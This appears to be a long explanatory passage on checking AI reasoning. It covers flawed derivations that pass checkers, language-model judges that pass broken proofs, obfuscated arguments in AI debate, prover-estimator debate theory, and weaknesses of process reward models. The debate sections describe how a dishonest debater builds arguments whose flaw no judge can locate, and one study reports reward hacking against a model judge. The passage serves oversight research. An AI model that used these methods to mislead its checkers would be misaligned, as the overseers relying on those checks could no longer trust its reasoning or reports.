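Even this checker can pass a wrong derivation, because it tests which quantities a step uses but not how the step combines them. In one problem about the bones of animals in a zoo, a model multiplied the number of crocodiles by the bones per lizard, and the number of lizards by the bones per crocodile. The step used all the right quantities and its arithmetic was correct, so the derivation passed all four tests with an answer of 22 instead of 20. On problems with 23 operations, 109 of the 1,735 derivations that passed ended in a wrong answer.

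Puduppully and colleagues also trained a model on derivations that they had swapped between unrelated problems, and it learned to write derivations unrelated to the question. Given a question about gila monsters and skinks, it wrote three lines about the ingredients of canned peas and canned broth, each with the value 0, and then gave the correct answer, 7. None of its derivations was valid, yet it answered about 82% of problems correctly at the lengths it had trained on.

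That figure depends heavily on short problems. The model solved nearly every problem with up to four operations but only 20% of those with fifteen, not far above the 15% it would get by always answering zero. A model trained to give the answer without a derivation did better overall, at 87.6%. Evidently the swapped derivations contributed nothing to the answers, and the network did short calculations without writing them down. A correct answer to an easy problem is therefore weak evidence that the derivation above it is sound.

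The models in this study had 124 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards, and the main results come from a single training run. In a second run, accuracy on the hardest problems differed by about ten percentage points, but 68% of the correct answers again had valid derivations. The invalid derivations arose even though nobody trained the models to fool a checker.

Larger models also reach right answers through bad reasoning. Guo, Yang and colleagues (*Right Is Not Enough*, 2025) had mathematics graduate students examine competition solutions by two 2025 reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B. Only 58 of the 117 correct answers had sound reasoning. The other 59 include solutions with calculation errors and other ordinary false steps, so the count does not isolate flaws between steps as the iGSM checker can. Other researchers have also found right answers with bad reasoning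 in physics.

### How model judges grade a broken proof

Most proofs have no record of dependencies that a program could check, so developers often ask a language model to judge them. QEDBench tested how well this works on 272 problems at advanced undergraduate and early graduate level. Five models wrote proofs, and 48 experts with doctoral-level training spent more than 1,000 hours grading them from 0 to 1. Seven models then graded the same proofs. A score of at least 0.9 counted as a pass.

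The experts passed 67.7% of the proofs and rejected the rest. Each judge's miss rate per derivation is the share of those rejected proofs that it passed. The rate ranged from 38.0% for GPT-5.2 Pro to 74.8% for Llama 4 Maverick. Overall, GPT-5.2 Pro passed 74.1% of the proofs and Llama 4 Maverick passed 90.2%, so the experts had rejected about one in six of the proofs that GPT-5.2 Pro passed and more than one in four of those that Llama 4 Maverick passed.

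Gonzalez and colleagues conclude from the judges' written comments that the models treat a proof as a "bag of valid mathematical statements," whereas the experts follow the chain from hypothesis to conclusion. A problem in graph theory illustrates the difference. A plane graph is a set of points joined by lines that do not cross. The graph divides the plane into regions, and its dual has one point for each region and one line across each original line. The problem required a dual with as many regions as the original graph has points, which is possible only if the original is connected. Two separate triangles, for example, have six points, but their dual has five regions.

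The experts gave all five models' proofs 0.5 because none of the proofs relied on the graph being connected. A Claude model acting as judge gave one of these proofs 0.9 and praised its construction as sound. A reader who pictures a connected graph, as most people would, may find nothing wrong with any line of such a proof.

In other cases the judge found the flaw but still gave partial credit. On the problem about function spaces, GPT-5.2 Pro correctly explained why one proposed function could not work, then gave the proof 0.5. It also gave 0.25 or 0.5 to submissions that contained only the problem statement and an error message. Partial credit makes sense for coursework, but as a way to decide whether a proof is sound, it has the same weakness as the mean, because correct statements elsewhere offset a fatal gap. These scores are below a pass, so these cases do not count toward the miss rates.

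The miss rates have other limits as evidence about flaws between steps. The judges graded whole proofs instead of checking them step by step. Experts failed some proofs that had only one small, isolated mistake, and a judge might reasonably have scored those slightly higher. Some of the missed errors were explicit. On one problem whose statement was false, nearly every judge gave 0.9 to "proofs" that relied on invented algebraic facts. The judges were the models available around the end of 2025, so newer ones may do better.

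More detailed instructions made little difference. The team gave the judges a second rubric that penalised using advanced theorems without derivation, which can let a proof skip the argument it is supposed to make. GPT-5.2 Pro's miss rate fell only from 38.0% to 34.4%, and Llama 4 Maverick's from 74.8% to 72.1%. The experts had graded with the original rubric, so the comparison did not cleanly test whether the judges could follow the new one, but the results give no reason to think a stricter prompt would solve the problem.

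### Checking the links

A more direct remedy is to write out the links between steps before checking them. *LogicGraph* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does this for logic puzzles, such as proving that Emma can enter a vault, given rules about PINs, fingerprints and security escorts. A language model first replaces vague references such as "from the previous step" with explicit ones and translates each step into formal logic. Prover9, an automated theorem prover, then checks whether each step follows from the premises it cites. A separate test checks whether the conclusion follows from only the premises the solution used.

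This method's verdicts on whole proofs matched those of human experts 95.2% of the time. Three language models acting as judges matched the experts between 71.5% and 83.9% of the time, even though they had reference solutions and the new method did not. The advantage may be smaller on other material, because Wu and colleagues generated their puzzles from formal logic, which makes them unusually easy to translate back.

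For proofs in ordinary mathematical prose, *Stellar Colosseum* adds a second reading after reviewers have checked the sections separately. A global verifier reads the original problem and the finished document as a single argument. It looks for omitted cases, sections that use a result under the wrong assumptions, and a conclusion that doesn't answer the original problem. It also checks whether a claim that a local reviewer accepted only conditionally is used as an unconditional premise.

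Several reviewers do this reading independently, and one concrete fatal defect is enough to reject a proof, however many general approvals the others give. If the defect is a mismatch between sections, the review must identify both the section that supplies the result and the section that uses it. Rejecting a proof for a single defect avoids the averaging problem in QEDBench, but it works only if some reviewer can say where the defect is.

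## Arguments whose flaw no one can locate

An obfuscated argument is a long argument that both its author and its critic know contains an error, though neither can find it. Barnes and Christiano encountered such arguments in 2020, when they tested debate with human participants.

### The physics debates

The team's debaters argued about physics questions, including one about icebergs and one about a circular train track, before judges who knew less physics. The team recruited the judges online and kept those who got all five critical-reasoning questions right and at least one easy physics problem wrong.

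In each round, the debaters supported their answers with sub-claims and objected to each other's. The next round dealt with a single disputed sub-claim, and whoever won the last round won the debate. The judge therefore examined only a small part of a large argument, and the method relied on the honest debater to steer the debate towards a part that was wrong.

Dishonest debaters found several ways around this, and the team could fix most of them. Some debaters made claims that were each correct but misleading together, so the team let opponents dispute whether a round's claims supported the answer. Others made vague statements and later chose whichever meaning suited them. The team fixed this by letting the opponent question a copy of the debater, or a teammate in the human version, who had not seen what came after the statement.

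Obfuscated arguments survived these repairs. Barnes and Christiano describe them by four conditions:

- A small number of flawed steps make the argument invalid.
- The argument is too large for a simple search to be likely to find one of them.
- Neither debater knows where the flaws are, so the honest one can say only that each step has a small chance of being wrong.
- The honest debater cannot convince the judge that someone would have found a flaw if there were one.

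The last condition matters because honest arguments can look the same as dishonest ones. Suppose an honest debater gives a long, correct argument that would fail if any step were wrong. The dishonest opponent replies that there must be a mistake somewhere, but cannot say where. Whether the argument is honest or dishonest, the judge hears one side say that errors are unlikely enough to trust it and the other side say that they are too likely. Any step the judge checks will be correct in the honest argument and almost always correct in the dishonest one.

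For comparison, the team began writing out some honest arguments in full. Two of them already had around 30 claims each when less than half written. At the ends of the branches, the largest disagreement between the debaters was about 100% versus 96% confidence in a claim. To side with the honest debater, a judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a claim, which Barnes and Christiano think is probably unreasonable to expect.

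They report that, as far as they could tell, they could build obfuscated arguments for every physics question they were studying. Their evidence consists of worked examples, without a measured success rate. When a reader asked whether they had shown the transcripts to other experts, the answer was "Not systematically." The tactic was less clearly useful in free-form debates, where a dishonest debater has easier options, such as changing the subject.

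### A number nobody can factor

RSA-2048, a number from cryptography, is a cleaner example. It has 617 digits and is the product of two large primes that its makers did not publish. Nobody has publicly factored it, but a computer can quickly show that it is not prime. One test uses the fact that if N is an odd prime, dividing 2ᴺ⁻¹ by N leaves a remainder of 1. For N = 15, dividing 2¹⁴ by 15 leaves a remainder of 4, so 15 is not prime, but the calculation doesn't reveal the factors 3 and 5. Practical tests for large numbers refine this idea.

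Now suppose a dishonest debater claims that RSA-2048 is prime, picks a number X, and argues:

1. RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X.
2. Apart from itself, it has no prime factor of X or above.
3. So RSA-2048 is prime.

Line 3 is false but follows from lines 1 and 2, so at least one of those two lines is false. The debater chooses X so that, as far as either side can tell, the two lines are about equally likely to be true. If an opponent could always tell whether line 1 was false, they could factor the number in about a thousand rounds by repeating the question with new values of X and halving the range that contains the smaller prime each time. An opponent who cannot factor RSA-2048 therefore has no reliable way to tell which line is wrong.

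The honest debater's argument follows a similar outline. The debater claims that a certain test for primes is reliable if some lemma holds, and that the lemma does hold. The dishonest debater can reply that one of these claims must be false, without saying which.

Barnes and Christiano did not think this example would defeat a debate. The two arguments look very different, and the honest debater might convince the judge that proving the test reliable is much easier than factoring. Failing to find a mistake would then be good evidence for the honest proof but not for the dishonest one. They were more worried about the physics arguments, which they could not tell apart in this way.

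### The same flaw in a model's derivation

An obfuscated argument can also appear in a single derivation, without a debate. Suppose a model divides the numbers from 2 to the square root of RSA-2048 into 100 ranges and writes a line for each, stating that the range contains no prime factor of that number. RSA-2048's smaller prime factor lies in one of these ranges, so exactly one line is false. If, as far as anyone can tell, each range is equally likely to contain that factor, a step-level checker whose scores are accurate probabilities must give every line 0.99.

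The sound 100-step derivation in the earlier table had exactly these scores, so no aggregation rule can distinguish it from the flawed one. Even the product is misleading here, because it treats the lines as independent, but exactly one of them is false, so the probability that all of them are true is zero. A primality test would show that the conclusion is wrong, but not which line is false.

A checker can end up in this position in two ways. The derivation may be short but contain steps that the checker can't judge, as here. Or people may be able to judge every step once it is spelled out in full, but the full version may be too long for anyone to check. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) explains how the second situation could arise. A model may learn shortcuts that solve a problem in relatively few steps, none of which a person could judge directly. If a derivation has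 1,000 such steps and each takes 1,000 simpler steps to justify, the version that a person could judge has a million steps.

Barnes and Christiano argue that human experts are often justified in being 90% confident of an answer even when they could not, in a reasonable time, write an argument that would justify the same confidence in a layperson. An expert may trust a concept because it has worked on many earlier problems, and that experience is hard to write out as a chain of steps.

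### Reading the whole thing

A checker who can read every step of a written derivation and decide whether each one is correct will find any flaw in it. This is why Barnes and Christiano would skip the debate when resources allow a full check. A reader of their post suggested that both debaters write out complete arguments in advance, in language the judge understands, and then quote from each other's. The reply was that this is close to how debate would probably run in practice, but works only for arguments short enough to write down.

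This fell far short of the original hope. Earlier theory had shown that a judge with limited time could settle questions whose full justification was exponentially long by following one path through that justification. But the proofs assumed that the debaters had unlimited computing power and could always find the flawed branch. Barnes and Christiano now think that with realistic debaters, a judge can essentially trust only conclusions that the debaters have enough computing power to verify.

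A full write-up can still save human effort. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* describes a protocol in which one AI system writes out every step of a computation, a second points to one step it considers wrong, and a person judges only that step. The second system can find a wrong step by redoing the computation, which takes little more computation than solving the problem. This avoids obfuscated arguments because the second system can work out every step, but the written argument must be broken down into steps of that kind.

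For most chains of thought, length is probably the smaller problem. A model or a patient person can read a few hundred lines, although they may still miss errors. Steps that the checker can't judge as valid or invalid are a more serious problem, because rereading the derivation doesn't help.

### Flaws without intent

A debater can construct an obfuscated argument without knowing where its flaw is. In the version for formal logic, the debater has to defend a false claim F. The debater picks any statement A that seems as likely to be true as false, and asserts both "A" and "if A, then F". Exactly one of these assertions is false. If A is true, the second is false, because F is false. If A is false, only the first is false, because formal logic counts an "if" statement as true whenever its condition is false.

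The debater can then split each assertion in a similar way, using new statements that have even odds of being true. After ten rounds there are 1,024 assertions. Exactly one is false, and each has a less than 0.1% chance of being that one.

In Barnes and Christiano's recipe, a debater chooses a sub-claim that is probably true if the answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if it is wrong. They argue for the sub-claim, use it to support the answer, and repeat the process. After many repetitions, either the debater is defending something true, or the argument has accumulated enough false assumptions to make a false answer easy to support.

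The recipe starts from an answer that "may or may not be true", so it doesn't require an intention to deceive. A model could follow something like it by accident if it settles on an answer early and then writes whatever plausible claims would support it. Revision may make the remaining flaws harder to find, because a model that corrects every error it can detect leaves only the errors it can't. This is the selection effect in Han's analysis.

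This also limits what a checker can learn by questioning the author. Cross-examination works against a debater who is hiding something, because the debater must either commit to the details or risk a contradiction. But an author who doesn't know where the flaw is can reasonably and consistently say of each of the 100 ranges that it probably contains no factor. Even a perfect lie detector would not help locate the false line, because the author is answering honestly.

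*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* considers testing the author's competence instead. In the factoring example, the critic chooses two primes, multiplies them, and gives the product to a fresh copy of the author. If the copy claims to know which ranges contain no factor, the critic can show that it is wrong, which casts doubt on the same claim about the original number.

This requires the critic to invent problems that resemble the original and have answers it already knows, which isn't always possible. The post gives a counterexample using puzzles based on a cryptographic hash function, whose output is easy to compute but hard to steer towards a chosen result. A critic can easily check a proposed solution, but creating even one puzzle together with its solution is hard. A reader pointed out that the fresh copy could also answer "I don't know". According to the reply, nobody yet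 knew how to make this protocol work, because it needs a way to show that the test problems are as hard as the original.

### A critic that only gives probabilities

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, take a different approach, in which the critic never has to find the flaw. One AI system, the prover, defends an answer by breaking it into sub-claims. The other, the estimator, only states how likely claims are to be true. After the estimator has given a probability for the original claim, each round runs as follows:

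1. The prover says whether the estimator's probability for the current claim is too low, too high or about right, and breaks the claim into a small number of sub-claims.
2. The estimator gives probabilities for the sub-claims, including how they depend on one another.
3. A random draw from these probabilities makes each sub-claim true or false, and the results determine whether the current claim comes out true.
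4. The prover gains or loses points according to whether this result supports its complaint about the estimator's earlier probability.
5. The prover chooses one sub-claim for the next round.

In the last round, a human judgement replaces the random draw. The prover's reward in any round is

$w\,a\,(v-p)$

where p is the estimator's earlier probability, and v is 1 if the claim comes out true and 0 if it doesn't. The prover's complaint a is 1 for "too low", −1 for "too high" and 0 for "about right". The weight w increases from round to round, and the estimator's reward is the negative of the prover's. The prover also gets a small initial reward if a random draw from the estimator's first probability agrees with its answer.

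In the example with the 100 ranges, the estimator runs a primality test and assigns probability 0 to the claim that RSA-2048 is prime. When the prover lists the ranges, the estimator assigns probability 1 to exactly one of the 100 statements being false, with each equally likely to be the false one. This is consistent with its earlier probability of 0, so listing the ranges doesn't help the prover. The prover then picks one range, whose statement the estimator has given a probability of 0.99.

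Suppose that a person could now look up the truth about this range, and that w is 1. If the prover has said "too low", it gains 0.01 in 99 cases out of 100 and loses 0.99 in the other, so its average reward is

$0.99\times0.01-0.01\times0.99=0$

Saying "too high" also gives an average of zero. The prover can average more than zero only if it knows something about where the factor is that the estimator's probabilities don't reflect.

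The general proof uses computational indistinguishability, which means that no test within a given computing budget can tell two things apart. Here the two things are the actual truth values of the sub-claims and random ones drawn from the estimator's probabilities. If h(x) stands for those probabilities on question x, the requirement is that for every test f that the prover could carry out,

$\left|\,E[f(x,z_{\text{true}},h(x))]-E[f(x,z_{\text{drawn}},h(x))]\,\right|<\delta$

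where E is the average over questions and random draws, and δ is a small number. The estimator can be ignorant of which sub-claim is false, as long as the prover can't exploit that ignorance on average.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an estimator meeting this requirement exists and needs only moderately more computation than the prover. They construct it by starting from uniform probabilities and repeatedly correcting any errors the prover could still detect. Nobody could run this construction, because every correction uses the true answers. The proof also does not show whether training would find such an estimator.

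The bound on the estimator's size is also multiplied by 2³𐞥, where q is the number of sub-claims per round. This is about a billion for ten sub-claims and impractically large for 100, so in practice the prover would have to divide the ranges into small groups over several rounds. The proof also allows the estimator to consult the prover's strategy at every stage of its calculation. If the prover were a much stronger model that the estimator couldn't consult, it might be able to identify the range containing the factor, choose that range, answer "too high" and receive 0.99.

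### What honest arguments must satisfy

The protocol's two guarantees depend on a number ρ, which measures how fragile an argument is. Suppose that each sub-claim's truth value is wrong with probability at most ε. An argument is ρ-stable if the main conclusion then changes with probability at most ρε, however the errors depend on one another. An honest prover that has a ρ-stable argument and can answer every sub-claim in it can expect a reward of at least

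$\frac{1}{\rho^{d+1}}$

where d is the number of times the debate breaks a claim down. For any prover, honest or not, there is an estimator that holds its average reward to at most

$\frac{\text{share of correct answers}}{\rho^{d+1}}+\eta$

where η is an error that shrinks as the estimator gets more computation. A prover that seeks reward therefore has a reason to answer correctly. If suitable arguments exist for nearly all questions, and training reaches a state in which the estimator responds almost optimally to the prover, the prover answers nearly all questions correctly. This is a guarantee about the average over questions and doesn't certify any particular answer.

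Some arguments are very stable. Suppose the claim is that most of 99 studies support a drug, and 66 of them do. At least 17 of the 66 would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so ρ is about 4. If the conclusion instead requires all 100 steps of an argument to be true, one error is enough to break the argument, and ρ is 100. Most mathematical derivations are of this second kind.

A small calculation with the reward rule shows why such arguments are a problem. Suppose an honest prover presents a correct argument that depends on all of its 100 steps, and the developer has set ρ to 4. The prover breaks the argument down once, and a person then judges the step it selects. If the estimator is also honest, the prover receives 1/4², or 0.0625. But suppose the estimator lies, claiming that the conclusion is certainly false because exactly one step is wrong, though it can't identify which. It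 gives each step a 0.99 probability of being correct, so its probabilities are consistent with each other. The prover can only choose a step, correctly say that 0.99 is too low, and receive 0.01. The estimator does better by lying, and the prover's reward for a correct argument is close to the zero it would receive for an obfuscated one.

If the developer set ρ to 100, the estimator would no longer gain by lying, but the reward for an honest prover facing an honest estimator would fall to 1/100², or 0.0001. Brown-Cohen and colleagues estimate that training needs on the order of ρᵈ debates before it gets a useful signal. Breaking the argument into smaller pieces doesn't avoid this problem. If the prover repeatedly halves a derivation of 1,024 steps, each division has a ρ of only 2, but reaching single steps takes ten divisions, so ρᵈ is 2¹⁰, or 1,024. The debates would then take about as much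 work as checking every step.

An earlier version of the paper, from 2025, had an error in its main theorem because of the way it defined stability. Three of the current authors found the error and replaced the definition.

### Solved or moved?

Researchers who work on debate disagree about how much the protocol achieves. Its critics argue that keeping out obfuscated arguments was always the easy part, since a judge could refuse to trust any argument that might be obfuscated. Barnes and Christiano had asked how to tell such arguments from honest ones that are equally long and fragile, and the protocol still can't do that.

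The honest proof that a primality test works is fragile, because it fails if any lemma is false. But mathematicians have concepts that let them judge quickly whether a proposed lemma is true, so they would probably find a false one. Nobody has a comparable way to judge statements about where the factors of RSA-2048 lie. Critics would like a protocol that accepts large, fragile arguments when the debaters could find any flaw in them.

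Supporters answer that the protocol does more than a blanket refusal would. It accepts stable arguments and discourages obfuscated ones, using an estimator that needs computing power comparable to the prover's. The limit on a dishonest prover's reward holds even without stability, so stability affects only how many true conclusions the protocol can accept.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept that both debaters may know the right answer and still have no stable argument for it. They hope that important questions either rest on many pieces of noisy evidence or need precise steps, and they suggest machine-checked proofs for those that need precise steps.

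The critics seem to be right about the derivations that process supervision deals with. Discouraging false arguments is useful during training, but a person reading a forty-step solution wants to know whether to accept it, and the protocol helps least with a solution that needs all forty steps.

### The cost of a fragile argument

In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), four of them from the same group of researchers, show that this drawback is hard to avoid and give a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. The prover breaks its claim into sub-claims and states which are true. If its opponent shows that the argument is more fragile than an agreed limit ρ, the prover loses at once. Otherwise, the opponent picks a sub-claim at random, with probabilities calculated from the structure of the argument, and the debate continues on that sub-claim. This repeats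 until a person judges the last one.

The opponent doesn't have to know which sub-claim is false. Suppose the prover falsely claims that most of 99 published papers support some assumption, and says that 66 of them do. At least 17 of the 66 claims must be false, so an opponent who picks one at random has about a one in four chance of finding a false one. If the prover says that only 50 of the 99 papers support it, a single false claim may reverse the majority, and the opponent might have to check all 50. The prover would lose this debate for making a fragile argument, even if all 50 papers did support the assumption.

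In a debate of d rounds, a false answer loses with probability at least 1/ρᵈ. With three rounds and a ρ of 4, that probability is at least 1 in 64, so about 190 repetitions give a 95% chance of catching the false answer, even though the complete argument could contain 99³, or about 970,000, separate claims. Unlike the earlier guarantee, this one holds for every individual question, and an honest debater can follow the protocol without knowing its opponent's strategy.

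Li and colleagues also prove a limit on what any protocol of this kind can do. Suppose every breakdown in an argument has fragility of at least ρ, and a checker must reach the right verdict with probability at least 1 − ε, whatever the truth about the individual claims. The number m of human judgements it needs is then at least

$m\ge(1-2\varepsilon)\,\rho^{d}$

For a 1,000-step proof that fails if any step is wrong, checked in a single round with a 5% error rate, the bound is 900 judgements, close to the 950 in the earlier spot-check example. Neither an honest, helpful opponent nor anything the prover says lowers the bound.

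The proof treats human judgement as a black box, meaning that the only way to learn whether a person would accept a step is to ask about that step. Real checkers also know where errors tend to occur. A mathematician who sees a division by x looks for the case x = 0, and may find the flaw in a long proof after reading only a few lines closely. Someone may therefore be able to check a 1,000-step proof by reading fewer than 900 steps, but the theorem implies that any saving has to come from knowledge about where errors are likely to be. In an obfuscated argument, nobody has that knowledge. Li and colleagues conclude that further progress on debate requires giving up the black-box assumption, though they doubt that the strongest known methods for doing so could be adapted to human judgement.

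### Trained debaters

Experiments have begun to test whether training produces the behaviour that the theory predicts. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) describe what they call the first complete trial of the prover-estimator protocol. They used reinforcement learning to train language models on reasoning tasks with long texts and checkable answers, and they report misaligned incentives even though they had carefully matched the rewards to the theory's assumptions. This result weakens the case that ordinary training will produce debaters that respond almost optimally to each other. It does not contradict the theorems, because they concern debaters that already respond this way.

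Other forms of debate have done better. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), a team at Google DeepMind trained models on mathematics problems, with another language model as the judge. When a single model trained on the judge's scores, the scores kept rising, but accuracy soon peaked and then fell. Training two models to debate before the judge raised both scores and accuracy.

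Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, compared debate with consultancy, in which one model argues for an answer unopposed. On problems in code, logic and mathematics, debate did better only when the judge was above a certain level of capability. One of the successful pairings had Claude Opus 4.6 as the debater and Opus 4.5 as the judge, and the gap between them is small compared with the gap between an expert and a layperson.

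Accuracy figures like these can't show how often a debater wins with an argument whose flaw nobody could have found. To measure that, experimenters would have to construct obfuscated arguments, mix them with honest arguments of the same length and fragility, and give independent experts enough time to look for the flaws.

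## How process reward models learn to score steps, and what they miss

A PRM can pass errors that any attentive reader would catch, as well as the flaws in obfuscated arguments, which nobody can point to. *Causal Reward Adjustment* (Song, Song and colleagues, 2025) includes a solution to a mathematics problem in which one step states that 5 ≤ x ≤ −5 and 4 ≤ y ≤ −4. No number is both at least 5 and at most −5, yet the PRM gave this step a score of 0.973, and the solution ended in a wrong answer. A PRM can make such mistakes because it learns to predict labels that only partly track whether steps are correct.

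### From text to scores

A developer builds a PRM by splitting solutions into steps, getting a label for each step, and training a model to predict the labels. The trained model then scores new solutions.

Developers usually split a solution into steps at its blank lines. In *ProcessBench*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found that some solutions had a blank line after every fragment, while others ran several inferences together in one long paragraph, so they had a language model redo the breaks. A PRM gives one score to everything between two breaks, so if a paragraph contains four inferences, a reader can't tell from a low score which one is wrong.

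The PRM itself usually starts as a language model that is already good at mathematics. The developer replaces the part that predicts the next word with a small part that outputs a score r between 0 and 1 at the end of each step. If the label y is 1 for a correct step and 0 for an incorrect one, training reduces the total penalty

$-\sum_i \left[\,y_i \log r_i + (1-y_i)\log(1-r_i)\,\right]$

For a step labelled correct, the penalty is 0.01 if the score is 0.99 and 2.3 if the score is 0.10. Among steps that look alike to the model, the average penalty is lowest when the score equals the share that labellers marked correct. So if labellers mark 30% of one kind of false step correct, a perfectly trained PRM will score those steps 0.3.

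### Where the labels come from

Human labels are the most direct source, but they are expensive, and people struggle with hard problems. The annotators for ProcessBench had doctoral-level training in mathematics but still hesitated over competition problems they weren't sure how to solve, so Zheng and colleagues gave them reference solutions. Three annotators labeled each solution, and up to two more did if the first three disagreed. The team discarded about 30% of solutions because they never got three matching verdicts or failed a later check.

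A cheaper option is to ask a general language model to judge each step. The PRM then learns to imitate the judge, including its failure to catch certain kinds of errors.

*Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) defines a step's quality as its potential to lead to the right answer, without judging the step itself. It estimates this potential with rollouts, also called Monte Carlo estimation. A language model continues the solution from the step several times, and a program compares each final answer with the known one. The soft label is the share of continuations that end in the right answer. The hard label is 1 if at least one of them does and 0 otherwise.

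The right triangle from earlier shows how this can go wrong. The model wrote that the hypotenuse was 16 cm, then used the correct 13 cm without saying so. Suppose six of eight continuations from the false line also switch to 13 cm without comment. The table compares that line with two correct steps from harder problems, again with invented counts.

| Step | Actually correct? | Right answers out of 8 | Soft label | Hard label |
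|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The hypotenuse is 16" | No | 6 | 0.75 | 1 |
| Good step, hard problem | Yes | 1 | 0.125 | 1 |
| Good step, very hard problem | Yes | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The false step gets the highest soft label because the problem is easy and the mistake is easy to repair. *SCAN*, a study of noise in rollout labels, found that some steps were rated too high and others too low.

More rollouts don't necessarily help. If a model has a 10% chance of repairing a false step, the chance that the step gets a hard label of 1 after N continuations is

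$1-0.9^N$

A hard label marks a step correct if at least one continuation from it reaches the right answer. If each continuation from a flawed step has a 10% chance of doing so, the step is marked correct 34% of the time with four continuations, 57% with eight and 81% with sixteen. Wang and colleagues saw this effect when they labelled 160 steps of grade-school problems by hand. Hard labels matched the human ones 86% of the time with four continuations, and the match got worse as they added more. Soft labels, which record the share of continuations that reach the right answer, moved closer to the human ones, but PRMs trained on either kind performed about the same. More continuations only improve the estimate of the chance of reaching the right answer from a step, which is not the same as whether the step is correct.

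One of the paper's examples appears to be a case of this. An exam question asks for the 13th term of an arithmetic sequence that starts at 18 and whose first six terms have the same sum as its first seven. The answer is −18. Math-Shepherd ranked a solution with the right answer first out of 256, while an outcome reward model selected one that ended in −8. The sum of the first six terms is 108 + 15d, where d is the difference between neighbouring terms, but both solutions get this step wrong. The solution ending in −8 has 90 + 15d, and Math-Shepherd gave that step 0.53 and the steps after it 0.38. The solution with the right answer has 108 + 30d, as printed, and Math-Shepherd gave that step 0.85. This second error doesn't affect the answer if the solution's sum of the first seven terms also contains an extra 15d, since only the difference between the sums matters.

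Potential is still useful to measure, because a developer choosing which half-finished solution to continue wants to know which one is likely to reach a correct answer. When DeepSeek-67B wrote 256 solutions to each of 500 MATH problems, Math-Shepherd's top choice was right 47.0% of the time, against 45.3% for an outcome reward model and 45.4% for a majority vote. Math-Shepherd also chose better on MATH than a PRM trained on PRM800K's human labels. Wang and colleagues suggest that this was because their dataset was four times as large and because PRM800K covers solutions by GPT-4, which differ from those of the open models they tested.

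### Good at choosing, bad at locating

The Qwen team at Alibaba compared the three kinds of labels more directly in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*. The team tested each PRM on choosing among eight solutions to each problem from seven test sets, and on finding the first false step in the solutions in ProcessBench. The ProcessBench score, explained below, runs from 0 to 100.

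| Source of labels | Labelled solutions | Right answers when choosing | ProcessBench score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts (Math-Shepherd's data) | 440,000 | 64.3% | 28.9 |
| Rollouts (Qwen's data) | 860,000 | 65.9% | 40.1 |
| Model judge (Qwen's data) | 860,000 | 65.3% | 46.5 |
| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 64.9% | 56.5 |

Training on human labels gave by far the best error localisation, even though that dataset was the smallest and covered only MATH problems, while half the test came from harder collections. The second and third rows are the most controlled comparison, because the judge and the rollouts labelled the same solutions. The four PRMs were within two points of each other at choosing solutions, and none beat a majority vote, which got 66.2%.

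A PRM can be good at choosing solutions but bad at locating errors, because tests of choosing count only whether the final answer is right. Zheng and colleagues found a false step in 3.5% of the solutions with right answers in the grade-school set GSM8K, 18.8% in MATH, 32.2% in OlympiadBench and 51.8% in Omni-MATH, the hardest of the four. A PRM that correctly gives such a solution a low score may lose a point on a test of choosing.

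Some PRMs seem to have shifted towards judging the answer instead of the steps. The Qwen team found that four public PRMs, including Math-Shepherd's, each gave their lowest score in a solution to the final step more than 40% of the time. These PRMs are also poor at the cases that process supervision was supposed to catch. ProcessBench has 259 Omni-MATH solutions with a right answer and a false step. A PRM that the team trained on Math-Shepherd's labels located the first false step in three of them (1.2%).

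The team's remedy was consensus filtering, which keeps a labelled solution only if the rollouts and a model judge place the first error at the same step. About 40% of the 860,000 solutions passed. A PRM trained on these did much better on ProcessBench than one trained on all the rollout labels, and about as well as one trained on all the judge's labels. Hard labels also worked clearly better than soft ones after filtering. This makes sense if the goal is correctness, because a soft label of 0.4 on a correct step trains the PRM to underrate it.

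The team trained 7-billion- and 72-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-Math-PRM on 1.5 million filtered solutions. The larger one located the first false step in 64.5% of the 259 solutions above. When choosing among eight solutions, it was right 69.3% of the time, three points better than the majority vote. But filtering can't remove an error that both sources make, so a false step stays in the data labeled as correct if the judge accepts it and the rollouts still reach the right answer.

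Developers are still looking for ways to label steps with less effort. *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* (2026) replaces rollouts with a measure of how closely a step is tied to the known answer, and outperforms them on all four parts of ProcessBench. A PRM in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) learned without step labels and beat a model judge by 8 to 14 points. A proof assistant can also label steps that someone has translated into its formal language.

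In *A Strong MoE Is All You Need for Process Supervision*, Deng, Liu and colleagues (2026) take labels from inside a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each piece of text to a few of its many subnetworks. They treat firm, steady routing as a sign that the model is confident in a step, and train a PRM to predict this confidence. When models rewrote their solutions from the lowest-scoring step onwards, this PRM led to the best or equal best final accuracy in all 30 settings tested. But a model can be confident in a step that is wrong. Deng and colleagues also tested whether routing tracks step quality by comparing it with the scores of existing PRMs, so the comparison would not reveal errors that those PRMs miss.

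Careful step labels are still useful. According to *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026), Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, which was trained on a large set of labelled steps, had the best overall ProcessBench result among the PRMs compared.

### How well PRMs find errors

ProcessBench has 3,400 solutions by twelve Qwen and Llama models. A checker has to name the first false step or declare the solution correct. If a is the percentage of flawed solutions in which it names exactly the right step, and b is the percentage of sound solutions that it passes, its score is

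$F_1=\frac{2ab}{a+b}$

A checker that passes everything gets 0. The table gives the scores on each part of the benchmark for several checkers, including a model from *GPRM* (Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026).

| Checker | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd's PRM (2023) | 47.9 | 29.5 | 24.8 | 23.8 | 31.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B (2025) | 87.3 | 80.6 | 74.3 | 71.1 | 78.3 |
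| GPRM-14B (2026) | 74.7 | 79.3 | 73.9 | 75.3 | 75.8 |
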